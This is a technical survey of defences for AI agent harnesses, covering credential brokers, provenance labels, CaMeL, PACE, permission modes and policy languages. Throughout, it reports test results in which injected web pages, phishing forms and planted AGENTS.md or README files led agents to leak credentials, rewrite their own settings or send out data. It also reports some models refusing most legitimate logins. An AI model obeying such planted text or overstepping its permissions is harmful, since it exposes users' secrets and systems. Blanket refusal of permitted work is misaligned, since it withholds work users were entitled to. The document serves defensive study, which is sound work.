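The gateway ties each approval to one request by writing the request ρ in a fixed form and computing a keyed fingerprint, h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ)), where k is a key the agent does not have. ρ contains the action type, the caller, the session, the inputs and context such as the recipient. The executor recomputes h before acting. If anyone changes the recipient after the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the executor rejects the request. In tests that tampered directly with requests and approvals, it rejected all 25 bad requests and accepted four legitimate ones.

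The summary is a deliberate release of information, which computer scientists call declassification. It is produced by fixed rules, without a language model. The rules keep up to eight items from each list or record, cut long text at 512 characters, and replace email addresses and account numbers with placeholders. Ma and Schmid tested them on 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place. In about 29% of pairs, the summaries also differed, so the model could have learned something about the secret. Standard email addresses, bank account numbers and web addresses never appeared in the summaries, but text in a subject line or in the first 512 characters of a message always did. A password in the opening line of an email could therefore reach the model.

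The main results come from tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Benchmark | Attacked cases | Failures without a defence | Failures with SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection in everyday office and banking tasks) | 629 | 31.48% | 0.64% |
| AgentLeak (leaks in systems of several agents) | 496 | 93.95% | 3.23% |
| Agent Security Bench (harmful actions after prompt injection) | 2,000 | 91.65% | 0% |

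The AgentDojo figure covers one family of attack texts. The AgentLeak figure counts leaks through the final answer, messages between agents and shared memory, and 15 of the 16 cases that leaked did so in the final answer. Ma and Schmid repeated the full Agent Security Bench test with four other models and again saw no successful attack, but they tried only 50 AgentLeak cases with another model.

The reference IDs and the executor's checks both contribute. On 24 attacked AgentLeak cases, removing only the reference IDs caused five leaks between agents, while removing only the executor's checks caused none. The executor can block a document from being sent, but it can't undo a leak once the model has read something and passed it on.

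Protection reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed when not under attack from 70% to 61%. CaMeL blocked every attack on the same cases, but its agent completed only 30% of the harmless tasks. On AgentLeak, the agent completed 77% of harmless tasks, but the test software automatically gave the user's approval to release final answers, so an agent may complete fewer when no person is available to approve them.

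SecureClaw has to recognise sensitive data before it can protect it. When Ma and Schmid made the gateway miss 1% of protected fields at random, protected values leaked in 18 of the 496 attacked cases. When it missed 20%, they leaked in 85. These counts use a different measure from the 16 cases above, so they are not directly comparable. An automatic detector found 99.2% of the sensitive fields, but it found every sensitive field in only 879 of 996 tasks. Marking too many fields as sensitive did little harm in the tests, so operators should mark too many rather than too few. SecureClaw's guarantees also require every outside action to go through the executor, and they fail if an attacker takes over the gateway, the data store, the policy engine or the executor.

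The policy allowed the harmful action in all four AgentDojo attacks that succeeded. Three involved the wrong person or missing context, and one changed the wrong item in a workspace.

### When the agent must enter a password

A broker works well with services designed for programs, but many websites accept only a username and password in a login form. An agent that uses such a site may hold the password and decide where to type it. A phishing page can then trick the agent by looking like the site where the user has an account, even without a hidden instruction.

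*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, October 2026) measures how well agents make that decision. It uses 15 invented services, gives agents fake account details and pairs phishing cases with legitimate ones. The phishing pages differ from the real ones in one of eight ways, such as a misspelled domain, a bare numerical address or an unencrypted connection. The benchmark counts what the agents submit, not what they claim to have done.

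In the directed setting, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In the autonomous setting, the user asked it to go through an inbox and did not mention logging in. In a recovery setting, the agent received a phishing message along with a genuine task, such as handling a real bill, and the test measured whether it ignored the false link and logged in at the correct address.

| Model | Leaked, directed | Legitimate logins not attempted, directed | Leaked, autonomous | Legitimate logins not attempted, autonomous | Safe recovery |
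|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 8.2% |

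All seven models leaked credentials in both of the first two settings. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked far less in the autonomous setting, but mostly because it submitted almost nothing, not because it could tell good pages from bad. Its rate of false refusals, which Ahmed and colleagues define as legitimate logins the agent did not attempt, rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

The label is somewhat harsh on cautious agents. A user who asks for help with an inbox may not want the agent to log in to a bank because an email requested it. In the recovery setting, Opus 4.8 never leaked or recovered in the cases that had a safe way to log in, but it flagged the problem in 722 of 768 cases. For some users, that would be the right response. An operator who wants the bill paid without supervision would consider it a failure. Even the best model logged in safely in only 27.7% of cases.

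The agents did worst on unencrypted pages on the correct domain. In the directed setting, Opus 4.8 submitted the password on 90.6% of these pages, and these submissions made up more than a third of its leaks. The password would reach the right company, but anyone who controlled part of the network between the agent and the site could read it. The agents evidently checked the site's name but overlooked the lack of encryption.

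### A destination fixed in code

Telling the models which domain was correct helped a great deal. In some directed cases, the researchers added a tool that compared a link with the official domain. Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 46.9% without help to 12.5% with the tool, and it attempted every legitimate login. The remaining 12.5% equals the share of phishing pages that used the right domain without encryption, which the tool didn't check. Llama-3.1-8B still leaked in 62.5% of cases, partly because nothing forced the model to use the tool or act on its result.

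Instructions were less dependable. The "vault policy" was an instruction to enter data only on an account's official domain, and no program enforced it. In the autonomous setting, it led GPT-5.6-luna to leak less and skip fewer legitimate logins. Gemini 3.6 Flash also leaked less, but the share of legitimate logins it skipped rose from 31.2% to 87.5%.

A harness could let a program outside the model decide whether to enter a password. The model would send a login request naming the account, and the program would fill in the password only if the page's exact address, encryption and certificate matched the stored record. All eight kinds of phishing page in CredLeakBench differ from the real page in one of those respects, so a correct check should reject them all. Ahmed and colleagues did not test such a design, and its effect on legitimate tasks is unknown.

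Placeholders offer similar protection. The agent could type a placeholder into the form, and a proxy like Docker's could replace it with the real password in the body of a request to the correct domain. A phishing site would receive only the placeholder. The substitution would fail on sites that transform the password in the browser before sending it, because the proxy would no longer find the placeholder.

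Neither method covers what happens after login. The browser then holds a session cookie, which lets it act as the user without the password, and an agent that can read the browser's storage may be able to copy the cookie. Websites also ask for other sensitive information. In CredLeakBench, agents that had submitted a password went on to enter identity and financial details on the next page. A harness would need to store the permitted destinations for these details too, but a person's address or date of birth has many legitimate recipients.

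### Authority, broad keys and new destinations

A broker can stop an attacker from stealing a key, but not from misusing the access it grants. In the mail-forwarding attack, an authorised caller sends the request to the correct mail service, so the broker adds the credential as it should, and the attacker receives the messages without needing the password. Without a further rule limiting which messages the agent may forward and to whom, the broker is a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler.

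Narrower keys would reduce the damage, but many services offer only broad ones, such as a single key for reading, writing and deleting. The broker can limit requests by method and path, a feature that joe-b-security lists as missing from the demonstration broker. This works if reading and deleting use different methods or addresses. Some services accept every operation at the same address, with the operation specified in the request body, so the broker has to interpret each service's format and keep up with its changes.

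Fixed destinations also protect a credential only if someone has chosen them correctly. An agent that works with a new supplier, website or MCP server will encounter hosts that are not in any record. If the model may add hosts, a phishing page can prompt the model to add it. If the user must approve each host, they face the same misspelled domains and lookalike pages that misled the models, often with less time to inspect them. An operator can keep the list short and accept that the agent will refuse some legitimate work, but no current broker can tell from a new address alone whether the user would want to send the key there.

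## Tracking the influence of untrusted content

A credential broker can keep a password from an agent that has read a malicious web page, but the page can still influence what the agent does next. A harness can either block text that it classifies as malicious, or treat all outside text as potentially malicious and limit what that text can influence.

### Detecting malicious text

Many detectors are classifiers, models that learn from examples of attacks and harmless text. A classifier scores each new text, and the harness blocks or flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. *PIShield* (2025) applies a small classifier to signals inside a language model as the model reads the text. A harness can also use a model-based judge, a language model that checks whether a text contains instructions that conflict with the user's request. Some guards examine the agent's next action instead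 of the text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard called DeAction, which compares each proposed action with the user's task, the current screenshot and a summary of earlier steps.

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so even an accurate detector can produce mainly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, an agent reads 100,000 emails, web pages and tool results in a month, and one in 1,000 contains a prompt injection. The detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless texts.

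| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged texts are attacks. If the harness blocks everything the detector flags, the agent loses 999 harmless texts, some of which it needed. If the harness asks the user each time, the user sees about eleven false alarms for every attack. A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more attacks. If it flagged only 0.1% of harmless texts and caught 60% of attacks, the user would see about 100 false alarms a month, and 40 attacks would get through.

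An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better, because they can learn from each failure.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew how each one worked. Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. Programs proposed attack texts, scored the results and revised the best candidates over many rounds. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. With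 Spotlighting's text markers, the success rate was as low as 1% for a fixed set of attacks but rose above 95% for adapted ones.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, so their results show that the defences can fail but not how much computing power an attack would need. Zhang and colleagues set a much tighter limit. They put pop-ups on copies of ten real websites and tested detectors, warnings in the prompt and guards on the agent's actions. Each pop-up showed an ordinary message, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, but its button led to a page or file the attacker controlled. A program could revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds. An attack succeeded only if the agent signed in, granted a permission or downloaded a file before the defence raised an alarm.

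The attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average against agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% against agents that also receive a list of the page's elements. The attacker's program could read the defence's explanations of its decisions, which is an unusual advantage. However, pages that fooled one agent also worked unchanged on others, so an attacker could practise on their own copy of an agent.

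Persistent attackers are also more likely to overcome a model's trained resistance. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker had the full budget.

The best evidence for detection comes from *PIShield*, which reports few missed attacks on four benchmarks, even when the attacker optimised the text to evade the classifier. This suggests that an attacker may be unable to write text that looks harmless to the classifier and still redirects the model. But PIShield's developers designed these attacks themselves, and many defences that later failed had also been tested on attacks designed by their own developers.

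Detectors can still stop known attacks and make new ones harder. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences that withstand adaptive attackers tend to use properties an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from.

### Provenance labels

A provenance label is attached to a value and lists the sources that influenced it. When a program computes a new value, that value inherits the labels of all its inputs. For example, if a harness joins a greeting from the user to a name from a web page, the label on the result lists both the user and the page.

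Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a hotel's email address and show it to her, then send a scan of her passport to her travel agent. The hotel's page contains hidden text that asks for passport scans at the address on the page. The harness keeps two kinds of label, one for where a value came from and one for who may read it:

| Value | Came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agent's address | User's contacts | User |
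| Hotel's address | Hotel's web page | Anyone |
| Passport scan | User's files | User and travel agent |

The permission policy lets the harness display a value from any source. It lets the harness send a private file only if the recipient's address comes solely from the user or her contacts and the recipient is allowed to read the file. The agent can therefore show the hotel's address, but if the hidden text causes the model to try to send the passport there, the guard blocks the call. Capitalizing the address or copying it into a note would not get around the guard, because the new value inherits the label.

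The guard doesn't check whether the page is malicious, so it would also refuse if the hotel were honest and needed the passport for a booking.

### What noninterference requires

Labels are a practical means to a stricter goal called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer described for conventional software in 1982. For an agent, it means that untrusted content cannot change whether a forbidden outcome occurs. A simplified form of the definition given by Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, is:

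|P(B | o) − P(B | o₀)| ≤ ε

Here B is the forbidden outcome, such as sending the passport to the hotel's address. The attacker chooses the content o, while o₀ is harmless content with the same permitted information. Both versions of the hotel page give the address, but only o contains the hidden request. Whatever the attacker writes, the difference between the two probabilities must be at most ε, a small number. The agent may still use the page to answer the user's question.

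A similar condition protects secrets. If the harness replaced the passport scan with a different one, an outsider should see no difference in what the agent sends out, except where the policy permits one.

Checking either condition requires comparing two runs, but an ordinary log records only one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACE* that a finite number of runs cannot prove that the condition holds in every possible context. Tests can find violations, but a guarantee has to come from the system's design.

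### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
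2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. A reading model extracts values from untrusted text when the plan asks for them. It cannot call tools.
4. The interpreter stores each value with labels for its sources and permitted readers.

A simplified plan for the hotel request might be:

```python
page = read_page("hotel website")
address = reader("Find the contact address", page)
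show_user(address)
send_file("passport.pdf", to=contact("travel agent"))
```

The hidden text on the hotel's page can make the reading model return a wrong address. It cannot add a line to the plan or change the recipient in the last line, because the planning model finished the plan before anything opened the page.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains the limits of this guarantee. The agent can make only the calls in the plan, but if the plan contains a choice that depends on the reading model's answer, the attacker may be able to make that choice. The separation also doesn't protect the values inside a planned call. If the user had asked the agent to send her passport to the hotel, the last line would use `address`, whose value the attacker could change. CaMeL covers this case with separate policies, which are short programs that check the labels before a tool runs.

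CaMeL therefore relies on the user's request, the planning model, the interpreter, the labels and the policies. Li and colleagues note that in current deployments, the planning model also receives the text of MCP tool descriptions. Tool poisoning could then corrupt the plan before the separation has any effect.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies leaks in CaMeL's label tracking and notes that the tracking has no soundness theorem, a proof that the labels catch every flow they should. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves described formal verification as crucial future work.

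In the tests of AuthorityFlow and SecureClaw, CaMeL stopped almost every attack but left most harmless tasks unfinished. Li and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with three newer models, as a comparison for their own system, and its protection varied much more. The most successful family of attacks worked 0.3% of the time with Qwen-3.8-27B, 28.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 36.1% with GPT-5.6-luna. The agents completed between 35% and 60% of harmless tasks. On AgentDyn, another benchmark of agent tasks, they completed none with two of the models and under 4% with the third. Differences in models, attacks or policies may explain why these results differ from the earlier ones.

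The drop in completed tasks may shrink. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, predicts that better planning and code generation will help. A better planner would still have to choose its steps before the page's contents were available.

### PACE: checking each call before it runs

PACE (Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement) leaves planning to an ordinary agent and checks each tool call just before it runs. Li and colleagues explain this choice with a downloadable skill whose code emails whatever text the model writes. They describe two versions with the same code and interface but different written instructions. One version tells the model to fill in a fixed template, while the other tells it to include a credential from its context. If a review before installation gives both versions the same verdict, the harness cannot safely drop its later checks for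 either one.

PACE handles a call in four steps:

1. It freezes the arguments and compares them with values from earlier steps to find out where each came from. A value derived from untrusted input is also untrusted.
2. It draws a graph of the paths along which untrusted or secret values could reach an unsafe effect. If it finds such a path, it selects the cheapest cut that would break it, which is often to block the call.
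3. It lists the effects of the call, such as the recipient and the file sent, and compares them with permissions that it derived from the user's request. Neither the model nor untrusted text can widen these permissions.
4. It runs, changes or blocks the call and records the outcome for the next check.

These checks do not use a language model, but they depend on a correct translation of the user's request into permissions, accurate descriptions of each tool's effects, and software that controls every call. PACE's tracing recognises copied values and a fixed set of re-encodings, but it can lose track of a secret that the model paraphrases, translates or splits into pieces.

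Li and colleagues describe two versions of PACE. The certified version always keeps the cut from step 2, and their proofs about separating untrusted sources from unsafe effects apply to it. The version they tested can restore a blocked call if the permissions from step 3 allow it, so those proofs do not cover every call in the experiments. The researchers do not claim noninterference for either version.

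They tested PACE on eight benchmarks with the same three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for the lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, the most successful attacks worked between 0% and 8.1% of the time. The agents completed 60% to 75% of harmless tasks there, at most three percentage points fewer than without a defence. PACE did worst on a version of InjecAgent with strengthened attacks, where 30.8% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-luna.

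Li and colleagues also tested PACE on 30 AgentDojo cases with attacks that adapted to it. The attacks succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%. The test used one model and gave the attacker 50 attempts per case, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

Another experiment switched the parts of PACE on and off in 1,167 cases with Qwen-3.8-27B. "Path check" in the table refers to step 2 and "authority check" to step 3:

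| Parts in use | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Complete system | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The path check prevented attacks mostly by keeping the agent from doing its work. The authority check gave nearly the same protection while letting the agent do far more, so most of PACE's practical benefit seems to come from comparing calls with the user's request rather than from tracing influence. The complete system also halved task completion on these AgentDyn cases, a much larger loss than on the full benchmarks.

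### Removing a value before the model generates

A harness can try to keep a value out of the model's output by instructing the model not to use it or by removing it from the model's input. *AgentSecBench* compares these two approaches. Alpay and Alpay consider a channel closed only if the forbidden value is absent from the text the model receives. The model can then output the value only by inventing it. A warning leaves the value in the input, so keeping it out of the output depends on whether the model obeys.

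Alpay and Alpay's benchmark has three kinds of task. In the first, a document contains an instruction to output a marker. In the second, another customer's secret appears beside the records the user asked about. In the third, a tool result contains an instruction to choose a forbidden tool. Every attacked task also has a harmless version. They ran two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with six defence settings, for a total of 576 runs. The trusted parts are the system instructions, the user's request, the policy and the software that applies the defence.

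The second and third kinds of task produced these results, with 16 attacked runs in each cell:

| Defence | Secret disclosed | Forbidden tool chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 15 |
| Markers around untrusted text, with a warning | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 2 | 0 |
| Removal of other customers' secrets | 0 | 16 |
| Removal of forbidden tool names | 3 | 0 |
| All of these combined | 0 | 0 |

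Removal protected the value it covered but did not protect against the other attack. The models disclosed the secret more often with markers and a warning than with no defence, though 16 runs are too few to show that the warning caused the increase. The first kind of task is a poor test of the defences, because neither model followed the planted instruction even without them.

The harness must also check the finished call, because a model may guess the name of a forbidden tool. Alpay and Alpay show that the chance of a forbidden action is at most r(q + (1 − q)δ). Here q is the chance that the filter leaves the value in the context, δ is the chance that the model invents a value it has not seen, and r is the chance that the final check misses a forbidden call.

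The experiment used much smaller models than commercial agents do. Its labels were always correct, its attacks did not adapt, and its scoring missed paraphrased secrets. These limits affect the measured rates more than the argument for removal, which holds for any model that has no other copy of the value.

Removal suits values that the task does not need, and SecureClaw's reference IDs extend it to whole documents. But the agent cannot show the user the hotel's address if no component may pass it on, so the harness has to keep the address and control how it is used.

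### Instruction files

All of these methods assume that the harness knows which text is untrusted. That assumption fails when coding agents load a project's instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents treat these files as trusted context by design. Anyone who can put such a file in the right folder can therefore give the agent instructions.

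Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, reported on 22 October 2026 that its software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package (Mynavi News, *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行*, 2026). The instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without a click from the user. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but this protection doesn't apply to plain text.

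Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that when researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it followed the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Codex first changed its own settings, which apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects also ran the attacker's command.

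Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers had to write a different file for it. In about half of the tests, it changed a setting so that its model traffic, including the user's login token, went to a server the researchers controlled. In about a fifth, the researchers could also run code during the same session. Help Net Security reports these rates without the number of attempts, so their precision is unclear. Most of the Codex tests used a harmless stand-in for the malicious package.

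The attack works only if someone opens an agent in the Downloads folder. About half of Forever's customers do this at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. An agent that browses the web could also download the file itself.

Gal Weizman and Omer Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. OpenAI took a similar position on an earlier NVIDIA report of an attack in which a malicious software library wrote an `AGENTS.md` file during a project's set-up. OpenAI replied that the attack did not add significantly to the risk of a compromised library. That is reasonable for NVIDIA's case, where the attacker was already running code, but in the Downloads attack the attacker starts with only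 a text file.

Some products ask the user whether to trust a folder before the agent works in it. Anthropic and Microsoft cited this prompt when they declined separate reports from Forever about the browsers built into coding tools, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Weizman replied that users always choose to trust the folder because the agent is unusable otherwise. The prompt also covers too much. Codex trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there, including files that arrive later.

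A harness could label each instruction file instead of the folder. It would follow files the user wrote and treat files downloaded through the browser as untrusted content. This should stop the Downloads attack, as long as copies keep the label. If the agent copies a downloaded instruction into its settings without the label, the next session will load it as the user's own choice.

Labels on files are less useful when the user has deliberately downloaded the repository. Strangers wrote its instructions, but the user may want the agent to follow them because they explain how to build and test the software. In tests reported in Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*, malicious steps in ordinary set-up guides led agents to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases. Such steps are also hard to detect. The file that fooled Codex was long and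 read like routine engineering guidance, but Codex refused a short request to install the same package.

### What labels leave unsolved

Labels tend to spread until almost everything is labeled untrusted. Once a model has read a web page, the page may have influenced anything the model writes afterwards, so a cautious harness has to label all of it untrusted. In the AgentDyn tests, PACE's path check found something to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, or 88%. The agent can do very little if the harness enforces every cut, but if the harness makes exceptions, its safety depends on the rules for them.

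The harness could label less text if it could identify which input had affected the model's decision, but the model's free text doesn't show this. Suppose an agent reads ten hotel reviews, one of them planted by an attacker, and then recommends a hotel. The recommendation may depend on the planted review without containing any of its words. A harness that looks for copied text will miss this influence, and one that labels the recommendation with all ten sources won't show which one mattered. No current design traces influence through a language model accurately enough to avoid both errors.

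Even perfect tracing would not determine what the agent should do when the user wants it to act on an outsider's text. If the hotel really needs the passport scan, the correct recipient is the address on its page, and a policy that blocks all such addresses prevents the booking. The user can approve an exception, or rules in a policy language can specify in advance which sources may supply a recipient. Either way, someone must decide whether to trust this page for this purpose, because the label shows only where the address came from.

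## Deciding which calls may run

The agent's permission policy determines whether it may send anything to the hotel's address. Harnesses build such policies from six main kinds of control, and most combine several.

| Control | Who writes the rule | When the check happens | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed and denied tools | User, administrator or vendor | Before each call | Which uses of a tool are acceptable |
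| Rule on arguments | User, administrator or vendor | Before each call | Other routes to the same effect |
| Operating-system sandbox | Vendor, with changes by the user or administrator | While the command runs | What the data means or who should receive it |
| Capability for one task | The application, for one request | Before each call, until the grant runs out | Needs that nobody foresaw |
| Policy generated from the request | A model | Before each call | Whatever the request left out or the model misread |
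| Approval | Nobody in advance; a person or second model decides | When the agent proposes the call | Limits on later calls |

A list of allowed tools might let an agent fetch forecasts but not send email. A rule on arguments is more specific and might let the agent run `git status` freely but require approval for `git push`. The harness, not the model, enforces both kinds of rule, as Anthropic explains for Claude Code.

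A sandbox confines a running program to certain files and network addresses. Anthropic says it needs both limits because without network isolation, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys, and without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

A capability for one task temporarily permits a narrow action, such as sending one email to an address from the company directory. The harness can also have a model derive the rules from the user's request, as PACE and AuthorityFlow partly do.

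### The defaults in two coding harnesses

In November 2026, Anthropic documented six permission modes for Claude Code:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt to the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | File reads in the working folder and read-only commands |
| `acceptEdits` | Also file edits and common file commands in that folder |
| `plan` | Research; edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| `auto` | Reads, edits in the working folder, and other actions that a second model approves |
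| `dontAsk` | What Manual mode runs and what the user approved in advance; the harness denies the rest |
| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything |

Deny rules apply in every mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this default for individual and team plans in August, and by November terminal and VS Code sessions started in `auto` mode on every plan. In this mode, the harness first applies the user's own rules, then allows reads and ordinary edits in the working folder, and sends most other actions to a classifier. Changes to sensitive files, such as git's records, shell start-up files and Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them.

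Claude Code's sandbox is a separate feature that the user switches on. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system then enforces file and network limits on every shell command and any program it starts. By default, sandboxed commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Access to a new network domain needs approval.

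Codex first restricts calls with a sandbox. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described defaults that turn off network access and limit writing to the current workspace, where Git's records and Codex's own settings stay read-only. Codex recommends this setup for folders under version control and read-only access for others. When the agent needs to act outside the sandbox, it asks the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends those requests to a second model instead, without widening the sandbox.

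These settings change quickly. In *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, Vaughan (2026) reported in August that Codex had retired `untrusted`, an approval policy that let only known-safe reads run automatically. According to Vaughan, users who want to be prompted before a particular command runs now have to write a rule for it.

The two defaults fail in different ways. Codex does not review a command that stays inside the sandbox, so the agent could delete a day's unsaved work in the project without asking the user. Claude Code's classifier might catch that deletion, but if it approves a harmful command and the user hasn't enabled the sandbox, the command can access anything the user's account can.

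### Why shell access defeats rules on tool names

Denying a tool by name achieves little if the agent also has a shell, because a shell can run any program. An agent denied the "post comment" tool can still post the same comment by running a shell command.

Rules that match the text of a command only partly close this gap. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows anything a Python program can do. Even a narrow rule for `npm test` allows whatever the project's test script contains, and an agent with permission to edit the project may be able to edit that script.

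Such rules are common. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version in June 2026 had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic put rules that allow any command at 5% and rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent, at another 43%. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which they attribute to the friction of constant prompts.

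Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest rules so that the classifier can review the commands they cover. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that any list of such rules will be incomplete. A sandbox is more reliable because the operating system blocks a forbidden write however the command is worded. But Claude Code's shell sandbox covers only shell commands, and by default the harness can retry a sandboxed command outside it. A stricter setting prevents these retries. To confine file tools and MCP servers too, Anthropic recommends running the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

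### Two harmless permissions that publish private code

Suppose a company keeps its code in a private repository and takes bug reports on a public issue tracker. It allows its agent to read the repository and post to the issue tracker. A customer reports that logins fail. The agent reads the code, finds the fault and posts a helpful explanation that includes forty lines of private source code. An attacker could cause the same kind of leak by filing a bug report that asks for a particular file.

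Both tools are on the allowed list. The arguments are also fine, because the agent read the right repository and replied to the right issue with ordinary text. A sandbox wouldn't help, because the agent needs access to both services. Claude Code's classifier has a default rule against moving private code to public places, but when Claude Code sends the review request itself, it leaves out file reads and tool results, so the classifier has to recognise the private code from the comment alone.

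A rule that depends on earlier actions can catch the combination. The crudest version forbids public posts once the agent has read the private repository. The Frontier Model Forum relays a related proposal never to give one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. Either rule would stop the leak, but the first would also block harmless posts such as "Fixed in version 2.3".

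Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language for finer rules of this kind. Applied to the issue tracker, it would work as follows:

1. The application declares the repository Confidential and lets only Public data go to the tracker.
2. When the agent reads a file, Agenra stores the contents with a Confidential label and gives the agent a handle, a name that stands for the stored value.
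3. To post a comment, the agent names the handles of the values to use. Agenra looks up the values and combines their labels.
4. If any of them is Confidential, so is the comment, and Agenra rejects the call before the tool runs.

Each label has a sensitivity level s, a set of categories C (such as "credentials") and a mark t that is true if the application trusts the source. Agenra combines two labels like this:

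(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

When two inputs are combined, the result gets the higher of their sensitivity levels and all of their categories. It is marked trusted only if both inputs were. Private code therefore stays private when public text is added to it.

To permit the useful comment, the application can supply a trusted tool, here called `StatusNote`, that produces a short note with only a version number and a status. The main rules would be:

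```text
flow allow post { to: sink carrying: { sensitivity: == Public } }
origin note { via: Post argument: body producer: StatusNote }
```

The `flow` rule lets only Public data reach the tracker, and the `origin` rule requires the comment's body to come from `StatusNote`. A separate permission can limit the agent to one comment on the issue the user named. A failed attempt counts towards that limit because the comment may have been posted before the error occurred.

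With handles, Agenra doesn't have to trace influence through a model's free text. But the agent can't explain the bug in its own words, and someone has to write `StatusNote` and vouch that its output is safe to publish.

Even short policies are hard to get right. In the researchers' example, an agent sends the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. Their original policy didn't require the message body to come from the tool that selects those fields. When they replayed calls recorded during attack trials, the policy allowed five calls whose body came from another source. Adding that requirement blocked all five and still allowed the six legitimate ways of doing the task. The agent could still run an attacker's text through the selection tool and send the result, so the researchers needed another rule to prevent that.

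### What Agenra's verified core proves

The part of Agenra that checks calls is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove properties of a program and have a computer check the proofs. For calls that the core admits, the proofs establish, among other things, that:

- permissions from both the user and the application cover every declared effect, and no permission exceeds its limit;
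- an argument with an origin rule came from the required tool;
- an address that the policy takes from a directory came from the designated lookup.

The proofs assume that the application labels its sources correctly, that tools do only what their declarations state, and that calls run one at a time. They do not cover the Python software that translates policies and starts the tools, and Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues do not claim noninterference.

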